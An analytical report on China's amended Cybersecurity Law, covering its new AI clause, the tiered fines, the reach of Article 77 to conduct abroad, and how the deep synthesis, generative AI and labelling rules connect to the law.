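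Supporters of the second view attach more importance to AI governance being written into a law. Zou Xuegeng (2026), an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, makes the fullest argument in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*. Zou notes that departmental rules such as the Generative AI Measures had already given equal weight to development and security, and argues that the amendment took the governance experience scattered across these rules and fixed it in a law. As later evidence that the principle has spread, Zou cites the Supreme People's Court's September 2026 opinions on AI disputes, which adopted the same balance.

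Zhao Peng, a professor at the same university, makes a more modest claim in the *People's Daily* article, that the amendment reflects a policy of planning development and security together. Zhao says the state should encourage innovation but also help the technology enter society smoothly, and so protect the legal rights it affects. This is a reason not to see the clause as pure industrial policy, though Zhao does not claim in the article that it gives regulators new powers.

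Zhang Yanlai, director of a law firm in Zhejiang, believes the clause provides a legal foundation for future AI safety rules, according to Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025). Xie writes that the clause, the Data Security Law and the privacy law together form the higher-level legal framework for AI security. Fang Yu (2026), in *统筹发展和安全 立法积极回应技术变革*, says the clause sets the legal boundaries of AI governance. Fang and Xie were writing for *Legal Daily* during the national cybersecurity publicity week of September 2026, which encourages favorable accounts of the law. But Inside Privacy, which advises companies, also expects more specific regulations or technical standards to follow.

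Zou is right that a principle has moved up from departmental rules into a law, but the requirements of those rules have not. Article 20 contains no duty to file an algorithm, label AI-generated content or undergo a security assessment, so the force of these duties still depends on the rules that created them. The idea of balance was not entirely new to the law, which has given equal emphasis to cybersecurity and digital development since 2016, in what is now Article 4. The specific rules Zou describes from the court's opinions concern fault, consent to the use of a person's likeness and the removal of harmful content after a complaint, none of which appears in Article 20.

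In an interview, Zhi calls the clause a solid legal basis for the healthy development of AI and for making the technology trustworthy and controllable. But Zhi also wants China to raise its systems for algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment from departmental rules to a higher legal level within three to five years, which implies that Article 20 has not already done so.

The claim that Article 20 provides a basis for future rules is more plausible. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry needs a legal basis before it can impose new duties on companies. Suppose the Cyberspace Administration wanted AI developers to report serious failures in their models, including those that involve no attack, data leak or prohibited content. The reporting duty in Article 27 covers incidents that endanger cybersecurity, and a model that gives dangerous advice does not clearly qualify.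 The regulator could instead cite Article 20, which calls for monitoring AI risks and strengthening supervision.

Whether that is enough depends on how strictly one applies Article 91. A strict reader could object that Article 20 tells the state to monitor risks but does not oblige companies to report them. Past practice suggests that regulators are less strict. The Generative AI Measures named the Cybersecurity Law as one of their legal bases in 2023, when it had no article on AI. The new clause makes such references easier to defend.

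Even on a generous reading, the clause does not let regulators impose large fines. The law sets no penalty for breaching Article 20, so a departmental rule based on that article alone would normally be subject to the low ceiling on fines in such rules. To impose the new maximum fine of RMB 10 million, the authorities would have to show a breach of another article.

Article 23's list of protection duties ends with "other obligations prescribed by laws and administrative regulations", and Article 61 sets penalties for breaches of Article 23. If the State Council issued an administrative regulation requiring network operators to protect their AI systems, a company that failed to do so could arguably be fined under Article 61. A departmental rule would not have that effect, because the list mentions only laws and administrative regulations.

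## January 2026: the new fines and liability for conduct abroad

The AI clause imposes no duties or fines on companies, but other parts of the amendment increase the legal risks for AI companies. Since 1 January 2026, Chinese authorities have been able to impose much higher fines on companies that neglect network security or leave prohibited content online, and to hold foreign companies and individuals liable for a wider range of conduct.

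### Old and new fines

Four articles contain most of the increases. Article 61 penalises neglect of the security duties. Article 62 covers malicious programs, unfixed flaws and security maintenance that a provider ends too early. Article 65 covers testing or certifying network security, or publishing details of vulnerabilities, in breach of national rules. Article 69 covers failures to deal with prohibited content. The table compares the amounts in the 2016 law (DigiChina's translation) with those in the amended text (CSET's translation). Amounts are in RMB, and "refusal" means the company did not correct the failure when ordered to.

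| Violation and trigger | Company, old | Company, new | Individual, old | Individual, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art. 61, ordinary operator: first failure | No fine | 10,000–50,000 | No fine | No fine |
| Art. 61, ordinary operator: refusal or harm | 10,000–100,000 | 50,000–500,000 | 5,000–50,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| Art. 61, critical infrastructure: first failure | No fine | 50,000–100,000 | No fine | No fine |
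| Art. 61, critical infrastructure: refusal or harm | 100,000–1 million | Unchanged | 10,000–100,000 | Unchanged |
| Art. 61: severe consequences | No separate tier | 500,000–2 million | No separate tier | 50,000–200,000 |
| Art. 61: exceptionally severe consequences | No separate tier | 2 million–10 million | No separate tier | 200,000–1 million |
| Art. 62: refusal or harm | 50,000–500,000 | Unchanged | 10,000–100,000 | Unchanged |
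| Art. 62: severe or exceptionally severe consequences | No separate tier | As in Art. 61 | No separate tier | As in Art. 61 |
| Art. 65: first failure | No fine | 10,000–100,000 | No fine | No fine |
| Art. 65: refusal or serious circumstances | 10,000–100,000 | 100,000–1 million | 5,000–50,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| Art. 65: severe or exceptionally severe consequences | No separate tier | As in Art. 61 | No separate tier | As in Art. 61 |
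| Art. 69: first failure | No fine | 50,000–500,000 | No fine | No fine |
| Art. 69: refusal or serious circumstances | 100,000–500,000 | 500,000–2 million | 10,000–100,000 | 50,000–200,000 |
| Art. 69: exceptionally severe impact or consequences | No separate tier | 2 million–10 million | No separate tier | 200,000–1 million |

The old figures for Article 69 are for operators that failed to act on prohibited content on their own initiative. For operators that ignored an official order to remove it, the old minimum fine was RMB 50,000.

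The old law set the same range of fines for a disastrous breach as for a minor one that did some harm. An ordinary company that leaked millions of customers' records faced a fine of at most RMB 100,000 under old Article 59, and the maximum is now at least RMB 2 million. For critical infrastructure operators, the fine for refusing to correct a violation or causing limited harm has not changed.

More employees can now be fined. Old Article 59 let the authorities fine only the managers directly responsible. Article 61 adds "other directly responsible personnel", so an engineer who switched off a security control could face a fine along with the head of the department. Bird & Bird expect the change to make individuals look for risks themselves. Zhi Zhenfeng, the legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defended it in a report by the state broadcaster CCTV that Huanqiu republished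 on 1 January 2026. He said that responsibility used to stop at the company or the job position and now reaches the person, which should make security staff more diligent. The law does not specify how to identify the person responsible, so it does not resolve SESEC's earlier worry that companies would name somebody with no real authority.

The amending decision, which Geopolitechs translated in full, does not change the penalties for hacking (now Article 66) or for running websites and chat groups for illegal purposes (now Article 68). Under Article 64, a company that skips real-name checks still faces a fine of RMB 50,000 to RMB 500,000, but only if it refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious. State agencies that neglect their own networks face no fine under the law, but a higher agency orders them to correct the problem, and the officials responsible face disciplinary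 action.

### What moves a case to a higher tier

An operator can receive the lowest fine in Article 61 just for neglecting a duty. Suppose inspectors find that a small chatbot company keeps no network logs. Under the old law, they could at first issue only a warning and a correction order. Now they can add a fine of up to RMB 50,000 to the first warning. The law firm CMS (2025) describes this as a new fine for general violations, and Linklaters notes that the authorities can now penalise various violations even if the operator has not refused to correct them.

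That first fine is optional, because the article says the authorities "may" impose it, and only some articles include it. Under Article 62, a software provider that leaves a flaw unfixed still gets a warning first, and the authorities can fine it only if it refuses to act or harm follows.

A case enters the second tier of Article 61 if the operator refuses to correct the failure, or if the failure causes consequences such as harm to cybersecurity. A company that repairs everything the morning after a break-in can still fall into this tier because of the break-in itself. The fine, which is optional in the first tier, is mandatory in the second, and an ordinary operator pays at least RMB 50,000 unless it qualifies for leniency.

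Above the second tier, the penalty level depends only on the consequences of the violation. An operator that ignores an order stays in the second tier if no serious incident occurs, and one that cooperates fully can still reach the third after a very large leak. Article 61 gives large-scale data leakage and partial loss of critical infrastructure's functions as examples of the "severe consequences" that define the third tier. Its example of the "exceptionally severe" consequences that define the fourth is the loss of critical infrastructure's primary functions. Latham & Watkins' *China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026) concludes that companies should concentrate on containing the damage quickly.

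Article 61 does not specify how many records make a leak "large-scale". Article 55 requires emergency plans to grade incidents by the harm done and the scope of the impact, and officials could use those grades, but Article 61 does not refer to them. Commentators have already confused the upper tiers. Linklaters gives massive data leaks as an example of the highest tier, but the adopted text puts them one tier lower, where the maximum fine is RMB 2 million.

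Under Article 69, on prohibited content, the first-tier fine can reach RMB 500,000, ten times the equivalent for an ordinary operator's security failure. A refusal or "serious circumstances" takes the case to the second tier, and "exceptionally severe impact" or consequences to the third. Latham & Watkins notes that the article neither defines these terms nor gives an example. Because the third tier covers "impact" as well as consequences, a widely seen post might put a company there even without measurable damage.

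From the second tier up, Article 69 lets the authorities suspend a company's business, close its website or app, or revoke its licences, in addition to fining it. In the top tier they apparently have to use at least one of these measures. In October 2025 the Constitution and Law Committee recommended deleting "may" from that clause. CSET's translation omits the word, but Geopolitechs' translation of the final decision keeps it. Closing an app is a new penalty in Articles 64, 65 and 69, and CMS think losing an app could hurt many internet companies more than the fine.

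Article 61 does not authorize any closures. Haynes Boone's *Strictest Amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law In Effect* (2026) describes the closure of websites and apps as an emergency power for cases such as massive data leaks, but the law grants that power for other violations. A regulator would need another article or law to close an app after a leak.

### Who can face the RMB 10 million fine

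Lawyers disagree about whether an ordinary company can face the highest fine for a security failure. The Library of Congress gives the maximum as RMB 10 million for critical infrastructure operators and RMB 2 million for other network operators. Haynes Boone's alert limits both upper tiers to critical infrastructure operators. Reed Smith (2025) gives the lowest figure for ordinary businesses, RMB 500,000, and RMB 1 million for cybersecurity businesses.

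Other accounts do not make this distinction. CMS describe the RMB 10 million maximum without limiting it to critical infrastructure operators. CCTV's report presents it as the highest in a range of fines for network operators in general. Latham & Watkins list both groups of operators under the top tier, but expect only critical infrastructure operators to face it in practice and others to pay at most RMB 2 million.

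The wording of Article 61 favours the wider reading. Its first paragraph deals with network operators and its second with critical infrastructure operators. The third, which contains both upper tiers, begins with "the acts described in the preceding two paragraphs", so it includes ordinary operators. This rules out Reed Smith's figure of RMB 500,000 as a general maximum. It also casts doubt on the Library of Congress's reading, since both tiers apply to the same acts and it is hard to see why an ordinary operator could face the RMB 2 million fine but not the RMB 10 million one.

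Articles 62 and 65 also suggest that the upper tiers of Article 61 apply beyond operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids or banks. Both articles refer to those tiers, though neither is about such operators. Article 62 covers suppliers that plant malicious programs or leave known flaws unfixed, and Article 65 covers testers and people who publish vulnerabilities. The references would make little sense if the tiers applied only to critical infrastructure operators.

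The example in the text makes the top tier unlikely for most companies, because few ordinary businesses can cause critical infrastructure to lose its main functions. But the words "such as" leave room for other disasters, and a supplier could also cause the loss that the article describes. For example, an AI company might host the scheduling system of a city's metro. If it neglected its own security and an attack through its servers stopped the trains, it would have caused that loss without operating the metro. The article's wording would allow the authorities to fine it up to RMB 10 million.

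Officials and writers close to the legislative process have nevertheless discussed this fine mainly in connection with critical infrastructure. Jiang's China Daily report on the September 2025 draft tied the upper tiers to critical infrastructure operators. Fang Yu's *迈入"智能时代"新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变* (2026) says the amendment raised the maximum for these operators from RMB 1 million to RMB 10 million. Fang, an adviser to the Chinese law firm King & Wood Mallesons, does not say that others are exempt. The Library of Congress' figures are so far a reasonable forecast of how the authorities will use Article 61, but they understate what the article allows.

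No such dispute arises over prohibited content, because Article 69 applies all its penalty tiers to network operators without mentioning critical infrastructure. A social network, video platform or app store can be fined RMB 10 million if the effects are exceptionally severe.

It is less clear whether the fines in Article 69 apply to chatbots, because the duty in Article 49 does not fit their answers well. If officials treated a prohibited answer as published by the company itself, Article 71 would place the case under other laws, and the fines in Article 69 would not apply. Article 69 could still apply if the company ignored an official removal order, because such orders come under Article 52, which covers prohibited information regardless of who published it.

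### Fines that can exceed RMB 10 million

The law's highest fixed fine is RMB 10 million. News reports often present this as the overall maximum, but two of the law's articles set fines as multiples of a base amount, and these can exceed RMB 10 million.

Article 63, a new provision, penalises the sale of key network equipment and specialised security products, such as firewalls, that lack the required certification or testing. If the seller made less than RMB 100,000, the fine is RMB 20,000 to RMB 100,000. Above that, it is one to five times the illegal gains, which the authorities also confiscate. A supplier that made RMB 5 million from uncertified products could lose that sum and pay a fine of up to RMB 25 million. The March 2025 draft proposed a maximum of three times the gains, and the Constitution and Law Committee later recommended a higher range.

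Jin's article in the *People's Daily* describes a case that shows the gap this provision filled. A telecommunications company won a tender from a provincial tax department with network equipment that, it later emerged, had not passed compulsory certification by the day the bids were opened. The company lost the contract, but the old law set no fine for selling uncertified equipment.

The amendment kept the other multiple, in Article 67, under which critical infrastructure operators that use products or services without the required national security review face fines of one to ten times the purchase price. If a large bank bought an AI service for RMB 20 million and skipped a required review, the fine would be between RMB 20 million and RMB 200 million. The amendment also requires the operator to correct the violation by a deadline and eliminate its effects on national security. Bird & Bird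 see the deadline as a grace period that gives operators time to switch suppliers. It does not suspend the fine, though, because the article requires the authorities to both order the correction and impose the fine.

Linklaters cites Micron, the American memory chip maker, as an example of the effect on suppliers. After Micron reportedly failed a Chinese security review in 2023, critical infrastructure operators could no longer buy its products and had to take remedial steps, such as monitoring the products more closely or replacing them.

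Article 71 removes the law's own fines for certain violations and refers the authorities to other laws and regulations. It covers three groups of acts:

- publishing or transmitting prohibited information
- infringing people's rights over their personal information
- storing or sending critical infrastructure operators' personal information and important data abroad in breach of Article 39

Under the 2016 law, the fine for infringing personal information rights was one to ten times the illegal gains, or up to RMB 1 million if there were none. The fine for breaking the data storage rule was at most RMB 500,000. These cases now fall mainly under the privacy law and the Data Security Law.

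### A large leak at a chatbot company

An imaginary company runs an AI chatbot, has annual turnover of RMB 2 billion and operates no critical infrastructure. It leaves a database unprotected, and a stranger copies the names, telephone numbers and conversations of several million users.

The company has probably breached two duties. Article 23 requires it to protect its network data from leaks, and Article 44 requires it to keep personal information secure. If the authorities treat the case as a security failure, Article 61 provides for a fine of RMB 500,000 to RMB 2 million because the leak is large-scale. The upper figure is 0.1% of the company's turnover. Each manager or employee directly responsible would also pay RMB 50,000 to RMB 200,000. Officials could fine the company RMB 10 million, or 0.5% of turnover, only if they found consequences worse than a large leak.

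Article 71 refers the breach of Article 44 to other laws, and the privacy law allows a fine of up to RMB 50 million or 5% of annual revenue in serious cases. For this company, 5% is RMB 100 million, fifty times the maximum for a large leak under Article 61. The people responsible could also be fined up to RMB 1 million each.

The company would not normally pay both fines, because only the heavier one applies to a single violation. If officials treat the unprotected database as a single violation and judge the circumstances serious, the maximum is RMB 100 million. The new fines in the Cybersecurity Law therefore make little difference to the most the company could be fined.

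The privacy law would not apply if the stranger copied only the company's model and source code, and these contained no information about identifiable people. The maximum fine under Article 61 would then be RMB 2 million, up from RMB 100,000 under the old law. But the Data Security Law already allowed fines of up to RMB 2 million for data protection failures that led to a large leak, so the amendment changes little here either. That law's higher fines, of up to RMB 10 million, are for more serious violations, such as breaking the rules on core national data.

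The new fines matter more when an attack takes the chatbot offline without exposing any data. In such cases, the maximum fine for an ordinary operator has risen from RMB 100,000 to RMB 500,000, or to RMB 2 million if the consequences are severe.

If the leak came from a flaw in the chatbot that the company knew about and did not fix, the authorities could apply Article 62, but the range of fines would be the same because Article 62 uses the upper tiers of Article 61. If the company had met all its duties and an attacker got in anyway, there would be no grounds for a penalty under Article 61.

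### When the authorities can reduce or waive a penalty

Article 73 says that the leniency rules in the Administrative Penalty Law apply to violations of the Cybersecurity Law. It contains no list of its own. Latham & Watkins, Reed Smith and Linklaters summarise the main grounds. An offender can receive a lower penalty if it:

- removed or reduced the harm on its own initiative
- acted because someone else coerced or induced it
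- confessed to a violation that the authorities did not know about
- cooperated with the investigation

The authorities can also waive the penalty. This applies to minor violations that the offender corrected promptly and that did no harm, and it can apply to a first violation with minor consequences. CMS also includes cases in which the company was not at fault, and advises companies to keep operating logs and other evidence of their efforts to limit the damage. Penalties are also subject to a time limit, which according to Latham & Watkins is generally two years, or five where a harmful violation involves life and health or financial security.

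The article distinguishes lighter penalties from mitigated ones. In Chinese administrative law, a lighter penalty stays within the normal range, while a mitigated one falls below the minimum of that range. If the chatbot company reported its leak before anyone else noticed and helped the people affected, a lighter fine under Article 61 would be close to RMB 500,000, and a mitigated one would be less. A waiver would be hard to justify because a leak affecting millions of users is neither minor nor harmless.

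Small companies have more to gain from leniency. The amendment lets inspectors fine a company for a first failure, but a start-up that forgot to keep its logs, caused no harm and fixed the problem at once should normally avoid a fine. Linklaters says the Cyberspace Administration often calls companies in for an interview before imposing a formal penalty, which gives them another chance to fix the problem.

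Haynes Boone's alert calls Article 73 a "safe harbor" but warns that it offers no absolute immunity. Whether a company benefits depends on the criteria in the Administrative Penalty Law and on standards that regulators have yet to write for how they use their discretion. "Safe harbor" is a generous name, because the Administrative Penalty Law already governed penalties under the Cybersecurity Law. Article 73 mostly confirms a protection that companies already had, and its value lies in reminding local officials to apply it.

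### Criticism of the content fines and the vague terms

A company can usually tell whether it keeps logs or encrypts important data, but it is much harder to tell whether a post is prohibited. The categories in Article 13 include content that damages the nation's "reputation" and false information that disrupts social order. A company that wrongly leaves such a post online risks a fine of up to RMB 10 million and the loss of its licences, while the penalty chapter sets no fine for wrongly deleting a lawful post. A cautious company will therefore delete posts when in doubt, and the higher fines give it a stronger reason to do so.

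The law also leaves unclear how actively companies must search for prohibited posts. Article 49 requires them to act when they "discover" prohibited information, which suggests that a company that honestly missed a post has not breached that part of the duty. But the same article requires them to strengthen their management of what users publish, and Fang writes that the amendment increased platforms' liability for breaching their duty to patrol content. If so, failing to search could itself be a violation. Fang advises live-streaming, short-video and social media companies to review all their content risks and train staff regularly.

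An official in the Cyberspace Administration's legal department defended the amendment in the *People's Daily*, saying that it matches the penalty to the offence and combines punishment with education. The official said Article 73 gives enforcement both "force and warmth" (既有力度又有温度). Zhao Peng, the law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, argued in the same article that the additional tier in Article 69 makes penalties more precise. The old law had only two levels of penalty for neglecting content duties, and the new third level lets the authorities treat exceptionally serious cases separately.

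Zhao has a point about the structure, because with only two tiers, one overlooked post in serious circumstances and a platform's months-long refusal to remove incitement to violence could lead to fines in the same range. But a third tier makes penalties more precise only if companies and officials can tell where it begins, and Article 69 gives no example. The leniency cited by the official helps a company after the authorities have decided that it broke the law, but does not help it determine in advance which posts are illegal or which effects count as exceptionally severe.

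Legislators explained why they raised the fines, but not why they chose the specific amounts. According to China Policy's *Rationale behind Cybersecurity Law revision*, Wang Xiang, the spokesperson for the Legislative Affairs Commission, said the penalties needed refining to align with the 2021 data laws and reflect experience in applying the Cybersecurity Law. The Constitution and Law Committee's report says that some members of the Standing Committee, government departments and members of the public wanted heavier penalties for certain violations. CCTV's report repeats a familiar complaint that breaking the law had cost less than obeying it.

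Foreign businesses had already complained about vague terms in the rules on sending data abroad. According to Geopolitechs, the US Chamber of Commerce and other organisations criticised these rules as broad and burdensome, and argued that they did little for actual security. Routine transfers within a multinational company could be delayed or blocked under unclear standards. The amendment did not loosen the storage duty in Article 39, but it narrowed the wording of the penalty. The old article on violations referred to all "network data", while Article 71 refers only to personal information and important data.

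### Liability for conduct outside mainland China

Article 75 of the 2016 law already made foreign organisations and individuals liable if they attacked, intruded into, interfered with, damaged or otherwise endangered China's critical information infrastructure and caused serious consequences. It also allowed the police ministry and other departments to freeze their assets or take other necessary punitive measures.

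Article 77 now covers any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, whether or not the target is critical infrastructure. According to Bird & Bird, a foreign party can now be liable as soon as it engages in such an activity, and severe consequences are required only for an asset freeze or another sanction. Bird & Bird think this closes a gap, because under the old wording the authorities could not act until serious consequences had occurred.

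| | Old Article 75 | Article 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected target | Critical information infrastructure | China's cybersecurity in general |
| Liability | Only if serious consequences follow | For any activity that endangers cybersecurity |
| Asset freezes and other sanctions | Only if serious consequences follow | Only if severe consequences follow |

According to a note by CSET's translators, "outside" here means outside mainland China, so the article also applies to organisations and people in Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

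Article 77 clearly covers someone abroad who breaks into a Chinese toy maker's servers and steals its designs. The old Article 75 did not, because the toy maker is not critical infrastructure. CMS lists cyberattacks, data theft and the unauthorised remote control of systems as examples of what Article 77 covers.

Other activities are harder to classify. A foreign researcher might publish a flaw in a Chinese AI system before the developer has fixed it, and attackers might then exploit the flaw. A foreign software company might stop sending security updates to its Chinese customers. Both could make Chinese networks less secure, though neither is an attack. In its first comment on the amendment, CMS noted that the authorities had not officially clarified which activities endanger China's cybersecurity. Latham & Watkins suggests that companies outside China check whether anything they do could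 endanger it, which is difficult without a clearer definition.

The rest of the law offers some limits. Article 76 defines cybersecurity in terms of networks and the protection of their data. Article 13 forbids endangering cybersecurity and lists prohibited content separately. A foreign chatbot that gives Chinese users a politically forbidden answer therefore does not obviously endanger "cybersecurity" in the law's sense. The authorities can instead have such material blocked under Article 52.

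The law's ordinary rules apply to networks physically within China, according to Latham & Watkins, so Article 77 does not give every foreign company the duties of a network operator under Chinese law. An AI company in California with no network in China does not have to join the ranked protection system because of Article 77. The article also does not set its own fine. It says that the authorities will pursue liability "in accordance with law", so they need another provision, such as the penalties for hacking in Article 66 or the Criminal Law, to determine the punishment.

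Linklaters is more concerned about the combined effect. The privacy law and the Data Security Law already reach foreign parties that handle data in ways that harm national security, the public interest or Chinese citizens' rights. Article 77 extends that reach to the networks that carry the data. Linklaters sees this as an extension of Chinese regulators' "long-arm jurisdiction" at a time when other governments are extending theirs. An asset freeze is a serious threat to a company with a subsidiary, bank accounts or customers' payments in China, but less of a threat to anyone with no assets there.

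As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published case in which the authorities used Article 77. The police have publicised many hacking cases, but they treat serious ones as crimes. Xinhua's *净网专项行动丨公安部网安局发布依法严厉打击黑客犯罪10起典型案例* (2026) describes ten cases that the Ministry of Public Security released on 30 November. In one, police in Mianyang took compulsory measures against nine suspects accused of breaking into a company's AI computing servers, stealing access keys and selling them. The accompanying legal explanation cites Articles 285 and 286 of the Criminal Law and does not mention the Cybersecurity Law. Local forces in mainland China conducted all ten investigations, and none of the summaries mentions a suspect abroad, so the cases reveal little about how the ministry would treat a foreign offender.

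The ministry has also proposed a provision that would apply more directly to foreign online services. In early 2026 it published a 68-article draft law on preventing and controlling cybercrime and took comments until 2 March, according to LexisNexis' *MPS Seeks Comments on the Law* (2026). Article 2 would make foreign organisations and individuals that provide services to users in mainland China liable if they broke the new law and harmed China's national security, the public interest or the rights of its citizens and organisations. It could cover the provider of a foreign chatbot with users in China even if the provider had not endangered any network.

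## AI rules of 2022 to 2026 and how they connect to the law

An AI company's duties to file its algorithm with the authorities, check its chatbot's answers and label synthetic videos come from three sets of rules, not from the Cybersecurity Law itself. The Cyberspace Administration issued these rules with other government bodies: the deep synthesis provisions of 2022, the Generative AI Measures of 2023 and the labelling measures of 2025. Each cites the Cybersecurity Law as one of its legal bases, and none sets a fine of its own. A company that breaks these rules can face the law's raised fines only if the law also punishes the company's conduct.

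### Deep synthesis: the rules of 2022

The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" means using deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to create or edit text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The best-known example is the deepfake, a realistic fake image or recording of a real person. The definition also includes question-and-answer dialogue, so the provisions covered chatbots before China had rules specifically for generative AI.

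The provisions bind companies that offer such services, the "technical supporters" that supply the technology, and users. If a start-up builds a face-swapping app on another firm's model, both firms have duties. App stores must check whether an app has completed its security assessment and filing, and must act against apps that break the rules, for example by removing them.

Deep synthesis providers must verify users' identities before letting them publish anything. They must also review users' inputs and the system's outputs, with software or human reviewers, and keep a database of features that help identify illegal or harmful material. Article 49 of the Cybersecurity Law leaves unclear how actively an operator must search for prohibited posts, but this review duty clearly requires deep synthesis providers to search. A provider with no review system would struggle to defend itself by saying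 it had never discovered an illegal video.

The provisions require less of companies on faces and voices. A company that offers tools for editing them must prompt the user to inform the person concerned and get that person's separate consent, but it does not have to obtain the consent itself.

### The Generative AI Measures of 2023

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They also cover companies that let other firms' software send requests to a model through a programming interface. Seven central government bodies issued the measures on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August.

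The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A bank could give its staff an AI assistant without following the Measures, but it would have to follow them if it opened the assistant to customers.

Some of a provider's duties begin before launch. It must use training data and underlying models from lawful sources and respect intellectual property. It needs consent to train on personal information unless the law provides another ground. It must also take steps to prevent discrimination and improve the accuracy and diversity of the data. If people tag training examples by hand, the provider must give them clear rules, train them and check samples of their work.

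Once the service is running, the provider must keep users' inputs confidential, collect no unnecessary personal information, handle complaints and work to prevent minors from becoming addicted. Article 9 of the Measures also makes the provider responsible, as a producer of online content, for what its service generates. This fills a gap in the Cybersecurity Law, whose duty to manage content concerns what users publish.

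Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report the matter. If a user uses the service illegally, the provider must respond with measures such as a warning, limited functions or suspension, and it must keep records and report the user.

The Measures have no separate penalties for foreign providers that serve users in mainland China from abroad. If such a service breaks Chinese rules, Article 20 requires the Cyberspace Administration to have other bodies take technical measures against it, which in practice can mean blocking the service.

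### Security assessments and filing

Article 17 of the Generative AI Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The deep synthesis provisions use the same test. Neither text defines it, but it clearly concerns services that can influence what many people think or help them act together. A public chatbot that discusses the news easily meets the test, while it is much harder to argue that a tool that only removes backgrounds from product photographs does.

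Under the deep synthesis provisions, a company can do its own security assessment, which checks a service for risks, or hire a professional body to do it. This applies to tools that generate or edit faces and voices, and to tools whose output might involve national security or the nation's image. Providers and their technical supporters must also review their algorithms periodically.

The national cybersecurity standards committee published more detailed guidance on 29 February 2024 in *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (basic security requirements for generative AI services). It is a technical document and does not have the force of a mandatory national standard.

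Filing means giving the authorities information about an algorithm or service and updating that information when the service changes. Under the Measures, a company needs a separate permit only where another law or administrative regulation requires one. Filing affects whether a product can reach users, because app stores have to check for it. A company that has filed under the deep synthesis provisions must display its filing number and link to the public information about the filing.

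The authorities accept filings for generative AI services as well as for algorithms. By 1 November 2025, 611 services had completed this filing, according to *互联网法治研究报告（2025年）* (2025), a review of internet law by the state research institute 中国信息通信研究院 (CAICT). Another 306 applications or functions had completed registration, a simpler procedure generally used for products built on a model that has already been filed.

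After a provider completes these steps, Article 19 of the Measures still lets inspectors ask where its training data came from, how people tagged the data and how the algorithm works.

### Visible labels and metadata

The deep synthesis provisions already required two kinds of label, and the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* explain how to apply them. Four Chinese central government agencies issued the measures on 7 March 2025, and the measures took effect on 1 September.

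An explicit label is one that people can see or hear, such as a line of text beside a chatbot's answer, a spoken notice in an audio file or a mark on the opening screen of a video. Services that could confuse or mislead the public must add these labels, including those that imitate a person's writing or voice, swap faces or create realistic scenes. If users can download the content, the file must also carry a label.

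An implicit label is hidden in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the content. It records that the content is synthetic, identifies the service provider and includes a reference number. The measures encourage digital watermarks but do not require them.

Platforms that distribute content, such as social networks and video sites, must check the metadata of what users upload. What they tell viewers depends on the evidence:

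- If the metadata identifies the content as synthetic, the platform must say that it is.
- If the metadata has no such label but the user declares the content synthetic, the platform must say that it may be.
- If there is neither, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI generation, it must say that it suspects the content is synthetic.

Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* reports that platforms are not required to run detection software on the content they host. The labeling system relies on users' declarations and the platforms' own identification of synthetic content. To limit costs, the metadata keeps information only about the latest platform to distribute a file.

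The official, named as Yu, also said that major platforms had complied quickly and that there was noticeably less room for disinformation, though this is the regulator's judgement of its own system. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) reports action against 13,421 accounts in a February campaign, which suggests that many users were still not declaring AI-generated content.

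A provider may give a user content without a visible label if the user asks for it and the service agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling. The provider must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

The labelling measures rank lower than the other two texts. Ministers signed the deep synthesis provisions as Order No. 12 and the Generative AI Measures as Order No. 15, the usual form for departmental rules. The four agencies issued the labelling measures with a notice asking recipients to follow them (Cyberspace Administration of China, *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Under the Administrative Penalty Law, a document below the rank of a departmental rule cannot create penalties.

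A mandatory national standard setting out technical labelling methods accompanied the measures. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains that such standards, whose numbers begin with "GB", have almost the same authority as laws and regulations. Standards marked "GB/T" are only recommended.

### From a broken rule to a fine

Article 21 of the Generative AI Measures contains the main link to the Cybersecurity Law. It requires regulators to penalise providers under that law, the Data Security Law, the privacy law, the law on scientific and technological progress and other laws and administrative regulations. The Measures' own penalties apply only "where laws and administrative regulations are silent". In that case, regulators can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If it refuses, or the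 circumstances are serious, they order it to suspend the service.

The April 2023 draft of this article included fines and the termination of services, but the final text dropped both, according to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023). PwC sees the change as an effort to balance regulation with technological development.

Article 21 of the Measures refers to the Cybersecurity Law as a whole and does not copy the amounts of its fines, so regulators did not need to amend the Measures when the legislature raised them. But not every breach of the Measures is a breach of the law. Regulators still have to find an article in the law that imposes a matching duty and another that penalises its breach.

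Article 15 of the Measures and Article 51 of the Cybersecurity Law both require a complaints channel. But none of the law's penalty articles covers Article 51, so a provider without a channel does not face a fine under the law for that failure.

The table shows how this test applies to an AI company's most likely violations. "Fallback" means the warning, criticism, correction order or suspension that Article 21 of the Measures provides for when no other law or administrative regulation sets a penalty.

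| Violation | Source of the penalty | Raised fines possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Neglecting network security or incident response | Cybersecurity Law, Art. 61 | Yes |
| Leaving a known security flaw unfixed | Cybersecurity Law, Art. 62 | Yes, if the consequences are severe |
| Leaving users' prohibited posts online | Cybersecurity Law, Art. 69 | Yes |
| Ignoring an official removal order | Cybersecurity Law, Art. 69 | Yes |
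| Letting users publish without identity checks | Cybersecurity Law, Art. 64 | No, the amount did not change |
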